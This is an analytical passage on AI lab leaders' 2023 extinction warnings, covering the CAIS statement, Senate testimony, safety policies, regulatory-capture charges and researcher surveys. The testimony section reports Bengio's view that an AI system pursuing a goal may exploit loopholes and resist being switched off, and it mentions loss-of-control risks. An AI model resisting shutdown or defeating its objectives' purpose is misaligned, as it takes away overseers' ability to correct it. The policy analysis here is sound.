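Many signatories had no special knowledge of AI. They included professors of law, philosophy, physics and infectious disease, a former president of Estonia, and the musician Grimes, and they came from more than two dozen countries. Most were academics, so commercial motives can't easily explain the list as a whole, though the executives on it may still have had them. But a physicist who has never worked on language models adds little independent evidence about them. Even if he thought hard about the arguments, he probably relied partly on Hinton and Bengio.

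It is also unclear how many people CAIS asked. 350 signatures would mean that nearly 90 per cent agreed if it approached 400 people, but only a tenth if it approached 3,500. The rate was probably high, because Hendrycks started with people he expected to say yes and had little reason to approach those he expected to refuse. The list therefore shows that many eminent people were willing to sign, but not what share of AI researchers agreed with them.

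Yann LeCun was the most conspicuous absentee. He had shared the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, and he was the only one of the three who had not signed by publication. No leader of Meta, his employer, had signed either. In Granovetter's terms, LeCun probably had a threshold of 100 per cent, because he rejected the claim itself and seven friends would not have changed his mind. The reasons Meta's leaders did not sign are less clear. They may have agreed with him, found it awkward to contradict their own chief scientist, or never been asked.

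A missing name is weak evidence that someone dismissed the risk. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years and had signed the pause letter, but his name was not on the list at release. Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction* guessed that CAIS had not asked him because he was too controversial.

CAIS did draw attention to one absence. In its press release, the list of companies whose executives had signed ends with the remark that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Journalists and Meta's own staff could then ask the company for an explanation. The same would presumably have happened to Google DeepMind if Hassabis had declined after Altman and Amodei had agreed. Toward the end of the campaign, then, a lab leader may have signed partly because people would have noticed a refusal, which would be reputational herding. Hendrycks designed the sequence to protect people who already agreed with him,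 but it could also have put pressure on people who did not.

Sunak quickly shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". CAIS pointed out in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction risk only a few months earlier, and that the administration's new research plan called for work on the "existential risk" of AGI. The plan was probably not a response to the statement, because a government is unlikely to write one in a week. It may show that officials in Washington, like those in London, had already begun to take the subject seriously when the signatures appeared.

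### What a signature shows about belief

At least one signatory did not believe the claim newspapers attributed to him. Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison, and he thought AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons. Spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

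The mistake is easy to make, because a reader who agrees that AI belongs on a list with pandemics and nuclear war may skip the phrase that specifies which AI risk the sentence is about. Still, probably not many others misread it as completely as Schneier did, and the three chief executives are even less likely to have done so. Altman had written at length about extinction, and a company's policy staff would check any such text before its head signed it and would have noticed the word "extinction".

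Careful readers could also agree to the sentence while thinking extinction very unlikely. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people at 0.1 per cent. The expected number of deaths is 8 million (0.001 × 8 billion), about as many as a severe pandemic might kill, so they could reasonably call the risk a global priority. They would probably be surprised if an article described them as an expert who fears the end of humanity.

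The signatories may have differed as much about timing. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) suggested that most of them thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, the harm AI was already doing deserved more attention. Schneier agreed with them. But the three were guessing at other people's opinions, and CAIS had not asked signatories for a date or a probability. A survey of the same 350 people would have been more informative than their signatures, though it would have received less press coverage.

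For the lab leaders, the signature was somewhat more costly than for a professor of philosophy. Lawyers, regulators and future employees could quote it back to them for as long as their companies existed. How much it reveals about their beliefs depends on when they signed, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a certain chief executive takes extinction seriously. If he does, he has a 50 per cent chance of signing when CAIS asks him before any other lab leader, and if he doesn't, only a 5 per cent chance. Once he has signed, the observer should be about 94 per cent confident that he means it:

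(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

Now suppose he is the last of the three. With both rivals on the list, a believer would sign 95 per cent of the time, and an unbeliever who doesn't want to look reckless might sign 60 per cent of the time. The observer's confidence rises only from 60 to about 70 per cent:

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.70

These probabilities are invented, but any plausible ones would make an early signature better evidence than a late one. The difference matters little for Altman, who had written about his fear eight years earlier, and somewhat more for Amodei, whose company had discussed catastrophe at length in March. It matters most for Hassabis, because there is little other evidence of what he thought about extinction before that May. If he signed before the other two, his signature would be among the best evidence that he feared extinction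 independently of them, but Hendrycks has not disclosed the order in which they signed.

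## Hearings, probabilities and the charge of self-interest, June to December 2023

On 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the extinction statement appeared, Dario Amodei testified to the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May. Two professors who had also signed the statement, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified with him. Senator Blumenthal, who in May had taken Altman's old remark about human existence to be about jobs, raised extinction himself in his opening remarks. He added that the dangers were "not just extinction, but loss of jobs", according to Hendrix's transcript.

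At a later hearing, Bengio misquoted Altman's line from May, saying that the technology could go "terribly wrong" where Altman had said "quite wrong". A witness has to explain what he fears, when he expects it and what he wants done, which the signatories of the 22-word statement did not have to do. The second half of 2023 therefore gives a better idea of how far the lab leaders agreed beyond that statement.

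### Amodei's warning about biology

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation already existed. Within two to three years, he wrote, people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Later, people might lose control of autonomous systems, which at the extreme could be "a threat to humanity as a whole". He asked the senators to concentrate on the biological risks.

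Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which keeps the number of capable attackers small. Anthropic had spent six months studying with outside biosecurity experts whether AI models could supply that knowledge. It found that the models of mid-2023 could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models two to three years later would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

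He called this a straightforward extrapolation. His rough measure of an AI system's power was the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these give growth of about 5.7 times a year at the low end (2 × 1.41 × 2) and 20 times at the high end (5 × 2 × 2). The total would grow about 32-fold in two years at the low rate and 8,000-fold in three years at the high rate. Even if we knew the right number, we would still need to know how much biology a model learns from that much more training. OpenAI had found with GPT-4 that it could forecast a model's general performance much better than its individual skills.

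The senators did not see the results behind the warning. Amodei described them "at a very coarse level of detail", offered private briefings and said that officials already briefed had found the results disquieting. He had good reason not to publish the steps that a chatbot could explain, since they could help an attacker, but he could safely have said how often the models were right, or how much better people did with a model than with a search engine. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice, which a chatbot cannot supply.

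The testimony is good evidence that tests Amodei's company ran in the first half of 2023 gave him a specific new fear. Among the three chief executives, his is the clearest case of new evidence prompting a warning. But the fear was of mass killing with biological weapons, and he presented it separately from existential risk.

Asked for his main recommendation, he said that Congress should aim to have restraints in place by "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and that otherwise "we're going to have a really bad time". The quotations are from the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*.

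Amodei wrote about extinction in much milder terms. The long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", he wrote, but he believed they were "at least potentially real". He mentioned that he had signed the CAIS statement, but described it as saying that humanity should not neglect these risks, which is weaker than calling them a global priority alongside nuclear war. He thought they were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, and suggested using nearer dangers as practice. But when Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Amodei described a fairly near danger, saying that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, though perhaps not "a whole, whole lot more".

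Like Altman in May, Amodei avoided the word "extinction" in his written testimony, although he had already signed a statement containing it. Russell, who did not run a company, wrote in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) that AGI would present potential catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction".

### Bengio and Russell on losing control

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio explains why he changed his mind about when human-level AI would arrive. He had expected it to take between a few decades and a century, but now expected it within a few years to a couple of decades. The methods behind ChatGPT were not revolutionary, but he had not expected training on more data with more computing power to improve results so much.

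He added that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates in the same way. If he described LeCun's view correctly, the two scientists saw the same models and moved their dates in the same direction, but still disagreed completely about extinction. New evidence about how fast AI was improving could not have changed LeCun's mind, because he rejected the claim that capable machines would become uncontrollable.

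Bengio explained that step by comparing it to a contract. A company that hires a contractor can't list every circumstance in advance, so the contractor can obey the letter of the contract and defeat its purpose. Someone who gives a goal to an AI system has the same difficulty. If the system needs to keep running to achieve its goal, it may resist being switched off. Developers usually discover such loopholes only after a system has exploited them, and with a superhuman system they might get only a few chances. He thought this could happen "in as little as a few years", but he acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks.

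Russell had worked on the same problem for a decade. He compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He thought the problem was worse with language models, because nobody knew what their objectives were. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also absorb the goals people had when they wrote it. He considered language models only "a piece of the puzzle", not AGI.

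The three witnesses agreed that the government should require tests and be able to take dangerous systems off the market, but they emphasised different measures. Amodei wanted models to pass safety tests during training and before release, and was open to either a new or an existing agency running them. Bengio wanted licences, as much investment in safety as in making AI more capable, and non-profit laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. Russell wanted a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and recalls for any that break the rules. A company that could not prove its system would never break them again might go out of business, so companies would have a strong reason to find out how their systems work.

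Bengio guessed that good regulation could make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely. Someone who believes that has a reason to accept very expensive rules. In March, by contrast, many critics of the pause letter had thought a six-month pause would remove hardly any of the risk.

Amodei also wrote that rigorous standards could well slow AI development considerably, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". This concession went against his company's interest, although a slowdown that applied to every lab would hurt Anthropic less than one it adopted alone.

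### How likely, and how likely what?

Amodei was the only one of the three chief executives to give a range in public that year. Fortune (2023) reported that in July he told an interviewer things would probably go really well, but put the risk of their going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". In October, on the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast, he estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark as evidence that company leaders are also concerned about catastrophe.

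Amodei's October figure of 10 to 25 per cent was for catastrophe in general, not specifically for extinction. In the interview, he added together failures of the model, misuse by people or nations, conflict over AI, and societies' inability to cope. If extinction made up a tenth of the catastrophes he had in mind, his figure for it would be between 1 and 2.5 per cent. Reporters have tended to miss this distinction. When he gave a 25 per cent chance in 2025 of things going "really, really badly", Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) described the question as being about the chance that AI destroys humanity.

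In July Bengio put the chance of AI turning out "catastrophic" at about 20 per cent. He said he had started from a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50 per cent chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplied together, these give more than 25 per cent, so he must have allowed for something else or rounded down. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, gave a range of 10 to 90 per cent the same month. In December Hendrycks gave more than 80 per cent.

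Altman and Hassabis do not seem to have given a numerical probability in 2023, though Altman said in March that there was "some chance" of the worst case.

In October, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said countries had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. He proposed starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions the proposal as an example of prominent people's concern.

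The CAIS statement did not mention climate change, so Hassabis was not simply repeating what he had signed. In this respect his remark fits reputational herding poorly, since leaders who were herding would be expected to borrow each other's wording. The comparison is also milder than the one with nuclear war, because few climate scientists expect warming to kill everybody, and an IPCC for AI would write reports but could not stop a lab from training a model. In the same interview, though, he mentioned both biological weapons and superintelligent systems as dangers, so he wasn't avoiding the more extreme risks.

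### Closed rooms and Bletchley Park

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a series of meetings on AI that autumn that were closed to reporters. Altman attended the first, on 13 September, with Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and others. The public knows about it mainly from what attendees said afterwards. Schumer said that when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, everybody raised a hand. This is weak evidence of what they thought, because anyone who kept a hand down would have had to explain why in front of rivals and senators.

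By the end of 2023 the subject was respectable enough for the Senate to hold a forum, on 6 December, whose title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio reminded senators in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that the best model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) drew partly on Russell's July testimony. Because the Senate was consulting some of the same people again, the second invitation is more a sign of official interest than of additional expert support.

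Altman, Hassabis and Amodei went to the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The governments there signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Amodei used his speech to describe Anthropic's new safety policy, which he hoped would serve as a prototype for regulation. Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding.

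Swoboda and colleagues note that Aidan Gomez, who ran the smaller company Cohere, criticised the summit's focus on existential risk. He wanted more attention for immediate and tangible harms. So a chief executive could still dissent in public that November, though Cohere was not one of the three companies whose heads had signed together.

| Speaker | Probability stated in 2023 | Dangers emphasised | Remedy emphasised |
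|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–20% that AI goes wrong; later 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Biological misuse soon, loss of control later | Compulsory tests, secure chips and models |
| Altman | "Some chance" of the worst case | Misuse, models that copy themselves | Licences, international inspections |
| Hassabis | None | Misuse, superintelligent systems | A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, as a start |
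| Bengio | About 20% for a catastrophe | Misuse, systems that resist shutdown | Licences, public research on defences |
| Russell | None at the hearing | Systems that pursue the wrong objective | Kill switch, recalls |

They agreed most about government oversight and least about how likely the danger was. The two professors also gave loss of control more attention than Amodei did. The chief executives would probably have sounded more alike if they had only been repeating one another. But their differences also match their jobs. For example, Amodei's company, Anthropic, had just finished a study of biology, and Hassabis, a scientist, proposed a panel of scientists.

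### Promises and safety policies

On 21 July, four days before the hearing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased models from theft, sharing information about risks and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Meta took part although none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement, which suggests that a company could make these commitments without much belief in the risk of extinction.

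The commitments also required little new work from the companies. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to test GPT-4, and Anthropic had tested Claude. Blumenthal praised the companies but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Bengio pointed out that each company probably had its own definition of a dangerous system. Amodei wanted legislation to go further and require every model to pass tests.

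The day after the hearing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices (Glenn, *The need for AGI regulation*, 2023). In October the forum announced a safety research fund of more than $10 million. A month earlier, Amazon had said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic alone. The forum cost its members little and gave them a say in what counted as good practice.

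OpenAI made a larger commitment on 5 July, when it announced a team to work out how to control superintelligence. The announcement said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, a warning OpenAI now gave in its own name, without hundreds of co-signatories. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips for products. But the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total supply tripled within a year, the promised chips would be less than 7 per cent of it.

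Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they are, and each higher level requires stronger safeguards. The company placed its existing models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophic attack. Anthropic would then have to protect it better against theft and misuse before releasing it. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to stop or delay.

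A policy of this kind costs a company almost nothing to adopt. It becomes expensive only if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. For example, a 20 per cent chance of a ten-week delay at $5 million a week has an expected cost of $10 million. A company that expects to cross the threshold soon is therefore promising much more than one that thinks it is far off. Amodei had told senators that dangerous biological skills might be two years away, so by his own forecast the policy could soon become expensive.

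Anthropic's own rule did briefly delay at least one release. According to a profile excerpted on Readwise, staff feared that a new model might have reached ASL-3 and spent almost a week checking before they decided that it hadn't. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with a first version of its Preparedness Framework. It rated the risks models posed in cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" in any category after safety measures, and would not develop one further if it still scored "critical". The board could overrule management. How well that safeguard worked depended on the board, and OpenAI had replaced most of its directors in November after they dismissed Altman and he returned within five days.

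Google DeepMind published no comparable set of thresholds that year. Of the three labs' actions in 2023, the computing power OpenAI promised and the conditional halts Anthropic and OpenAI promised were potentially the most expensive. All of these depended on the companies keeping their promises, which they were free to rewrite.

### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics had questioned the leaders' motives from the day the extinction statement came out. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told the magazine that most of the executives "mean well", but compared them to someone who shouts "hold me back!" with no intention of starting a fight. In the critics' view, the warning also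 distracts from biased systems, badly paid labour and data taken without permission.

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a June essay that AI company leaders' calls for regulation were an attempt at regulatory capture. He borrowed an old account of Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In AI, he argued, the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few companies and shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. His argument allows that some people who fear AI are sincere, and that their moral case helps the companies get the rules they want.

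Andrew Ng, who had taught Altman at Stanford and later co-founded Google's main AI research team, made a similar accusation in October. He said some large companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, and that fear of extinction gave their lobbyists a weapon. Around the same time, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying and attempted regulatory capture. He thought the real catastrophe would be a few companies controlling AI, and that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio were helping to bring it about.

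All three critics had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, and Andreessen and Ng invested in start-ups. As with the lab leaders, these interests are a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

They were right about how some of the proposed rules would affect open models. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block a user or change what the model will do. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anybody can copy and alter them, and the company cannot get them back. A law requiring developers to recall a dangerous model would therefore be inconvenient for Anthropic and almost impossible for Meta to obey.

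Amodei explained this difference to the senators. He had little objection to the open models released so far, and thought smaller ones could do more good than harm, but he said larger ones were "going down a very dangerous path". He wanted to treat small developers' releases differently from those of companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. This would spare the start-ups Andreessen was worried about and mainly affect Meta. Blumenthal had opened the exchange by bringing up Meta's model LLaMA and suggesting that business decisions might have driven its release.

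Bengio, who didn't own a lab, held much the same view. He said that training a large model might cost $100 million but adapting a published one to produce propaganda costs very little, so governments should stop companies from releasing more of them. Someone can therefore oppose the release of powerful open models without profiting from a ban. But this doesn't show that Amodei would have held the same view if Anthropic had been giving its models away.

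Hawley was more interested in who owned the labs. He got Amodei to confirm that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 per cent. Google also owned DeepMind outright, so it had money in two of the three rival companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement. Amodei said that Google had no seat on Anthropic's board and that the companies' relationship was mostly about hardware. There is no sign that Google told the head of either company what to say, but its stakes in both made the three signatures less independent than they looked.

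The warnings evidently did not scare investors away. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) described Anthropic in its headline as having "just received billions from Amazon and Google". This weakens one argument for the executives' sincerity, that no sensible businessman would tell the public his product might end the world unless he believed it.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that the warnings attracted investment and find no evidence for it. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but the argument is sound, because investors who had used ChatGPT could see its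 commercial potential without a warning about extinction.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In June 2023 TIME published documents showing what OpenAI had privately asked for from European Union officials. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 did not classify all such models as high-risk and gave their developers lighter duties. TIME reported that the text included several of OpenAI's suggestions.

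The documents cast doubt on OpenAI's public appeals for regulation. In May, Altman had asked the Senate to require licences for advanced AI. That same month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its comments.

But the documents are hard to reconcile with Andreessen, Ng and LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture. A company seeking regulatory capture wants heavy rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In Brussels, OpenAI lobbied, as companies ordinarily do, for lighter rules on a model it was already selling. Those rules would also have helped anyone building a similar model.

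The paper also predates ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, so OpenAI did not write it to exploit the public alarm. In it, OpenAI argues, roughly as Altman did later, that strict rules should wait for much more dangerous systems. Someone who sincerely believed this and someone who only wanted to postpone expensive rules would act differently once a law threatened to restrict OpenAI's next model. The documents concern an old model, so they don't show which motive OpenAI had.

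### What the replies answer

The oldest reply to the charge that the warnings were marketing is that Legg and Altman had voiced fears of extinction from AI years before ChatGPT, so they did not invent them to sell chatbots. This reply offers little defense of Hassabis and Amodei, and it does not address the charge of regulatory capture, because someone who sincerely fears extinction can still favor rules that benefit his company.

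Others replied that most people who signed the extinction statement had no company that stood to gain. Swoboda and colleagues make this point about the academics, politicians and philanthropists who signed. Their signatures show that people with nothing to sell also take extinction seriously. This does not refute Andreessen's argument, because he assumes that the bootleggers have honest allies, and the motives of other signatories do not show why Altman signed.

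Bengio gave the senators a general reason to trust academics. Many of them have no commercial ties, he said, and "they have a reputation to keep", meaning that professors who say foolish things damage their careers. But in Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding, people with a reputation to keep may find it safest to say what their colleagues say. Academics' independence from companies is therefore a good answer to the charge of greed, but it doesn't rule out conformity.

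Hendrycks answered the separate complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Popular Science reported his view that society should not neglect either problem. That is reasonable in principle, but senators have limited time. They spent much of the July hearing on elections, scams, musicians' pay and foreign labour, which suggests that talk of extinction had not crowded out everything else.

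Hassabis replied to LeCun on CNBC on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. He said that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that his company was not seeking regulatory capture. He thought people should begin discussing how to govern superintelligent systems well before anybody built one, which answers those who consider the discussion premature. But he only denied the charge of capture, and he would have done that whether or not LeCun was right. He could have answered it better by naming a rule he wanted that would hurt Google more than its rivals.

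## Whether beliefs changed or only public speech

Lab leaders' public remarks are poor evidence of whether they changed their minds in 2023, because investors, senators and rivals were listening. Anonymous surveys of researchers avoid most of that problem. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran one in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and another in October 2023, less than five months after the extinction statement. By the second survey, respondents had seen the same public models as everyone else, and few of them had a company to promote. If those models made extinction look more likely, their estimates should have risen between the surveys.

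Their estimates stayed about where they were. But the date by which they expected human-level AI moved 13 years closer.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger 2023 survey, which covered six conferences and journals and offered respondents $50.

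In both surveys, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It then told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked some respondents directly about AI causing extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and asked others a version of that question about people failing to control AI.

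| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses (response rate) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome: mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: median and mean | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
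| The same through loss of control: median and mean | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |

AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 date as 2059, and it became 2060 when Grace and colleagues cleaned the data again.

To get these dates, AI Impacts asked each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a curve to them, and found the year in which the average of all the curves reached 50 per cent. The result depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, people who were given a probability and had to name a year put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while people who were given a year and had to name a probability put it 34 years away. Both figures are shorter than the combined 37 years of 2022, so the wording can't explain the change. The wider sample doesn't seem to explain it either, since the people from NeurIPS and ICML answered much like the rest. In the peer-reviewed version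 of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025 under the same title, the shift was statistically significant, at least among people who had to name a year.

The general date moved much further than the dates for particular tasks. For the 32 tasks the surveys had in common, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a star's, researchers brought the dates forward by an average of only one year, and they pushed 11 of them back. Perhaps ChatGPT impressed them mainly by doing many different things passably, which is a reason to revise the general date more than the date for any one task. Or the general date may partly reflect the mood of the field, which headlines can also affect. In either case, the large shift came after the summer of 2022, because the general date had moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022.

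By contrast, the median risk estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. It had also been 9 per cent in 2016, so the fall may reflect an unusual 2022 rather than growing reassurance. On the direct questions about extinction, the mean rose by half a percentage point in one version and fell by about one in the other.

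The two surveys are hard to reconcile with a widespread change in belief, but they could have missed a modest rise. Only 149 people answered the first direct question in 2022, and their answers varied enormously, so the results are compatible with an increase of up to about four percentage points in the mean.

The 2022 figures may matter more than the comparison for explaining the leaders' behaviour. Before ChatGPT existed, and ten months before anyone signed the extinction statement, nearly half of the researchers surveyed privately gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but very few were saying so in public. This supports Hendrycks's claim that many people in AI were worried and kept it to themselves, and the evidence comes from people who had nothing to do with his campaign. However, a quarter of the respondents put the chance at zero, so nobody could have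 assumed that a colleague agreed with them.

The taboo also seems to have continued after the statement. In October 2023, 55 per cent of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some of them were presumably thinking of the general public's concerns rather than their own.

### Nearer dates without higher risk

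A person can warn more loudly without thinking that the danger has grown. Let q be the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparable once high-level machine intelligence exists, and F(T) the chance that it exists by year T. If disaster follows immediately, the risk by year T is

R(T) = q × F(T)

The median survey answer put the risk at 5 per cent if the machines arrive. The 2023 forecast gives a 50 per cent chance that they arrive by 2047, while a straight line between the two dates of the 2022 forecast gives about 33 per cent. If the 5 per cent figure stays the same, the risk by 2047 therefore rises by half, from about 1.7 to 2.5 per cent. Over an unlimited period, the chance of arrival approaches 100 per cent in both forecasts, so the total risk is 5 per cent in both. Respondents to the outcome question had to assume that the machines would eventually arrive, so their answers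 measured the risk given arrival and could hardly have reflected a change in dates.

Legg predicted in 2011 that the study of AGI risks would stay on the fringe until people thought human-level AI might come within their lifetimes. Someone aged 40 in 2022 would be 78 in 2060 and 65 in 2047.

Nearer dates also leave less time to prepare. The halfway point was 38 years away in the 2022 survey and 24 years away in the 2023 survey. Someone who thought it would take 30 years to learn how to make such systems safe had eight years to spare in the first survey and was six years short in the second. That person should also have raised q, because hurried work is more likely to fail, but the median researcher did not raise it.

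Researchers may have kept their estimate at 5 per cent, even though they expected to have less time, because they doubted that extra time would help. Or something reassuring may have offset the loss of time, such as chatbots that mostly did what people asked or governments that had begun to pay attention. People also give 5 per cent as a round number when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible", and some of them will give it again a year later whatever has happened in between.

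The surveys show little sign of greater urgency among the researchers either. In 2022, 69 per cent wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did, and in 2023 the figure was 70 per cent. Because the question asked about priority relative to current levels, which had probably risen, the steady share may reflect a somewhat higher demand. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose a slower pace than the current one and 38 per cent chose a faster one.

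Many researchers may not have connected better models with danger. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people in AI, most of them academics. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the standard term for the argument that AI will tend to seek power whatever its goals. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. The sample was small, only about 10 per cent of those contacted replied, and people may read about a danger because it already worries them. Grace and colleagues found the same association and give the same caution. Among their respondents, 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little.

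The surveys are an imperfect guide to what the three chief executives believed. Altman and Amodei had known the argument that AI could cause human extinction since at least 2015. A better language model might therefore have alarmed them without alarming a researcher who had never heard the argument.

### The median moves later

AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date had moved a further five years closer, to 2042, and this time the median answer to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment rose too, from 5 to 10 per cent.

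The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, a smaller change than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when the share answering 10 per cent or more goes from slightly under half to slightly over half. Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 per cent.

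Even so, the median was still 5 per cent in October 2023, more than four months after the chief executives signed, so the later increase can't have prompted them to sign. By December 2024 researchers had spent more than a year reading that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading labs took extinction seriously, and some may have raised their own estimates to match, as in an informational cascade. Newer models are an equally good explanation for the increase, and the survey can't distinguish between the two. Only 10 per cent of those invited replied. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

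### Forecasters who argued for months

The absolute level of these estimates deserves little confidence. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave far lower answers. Comparing answers to the same question in different years avoids some of this problem, but it doesn't show that 5 per cent is correct.

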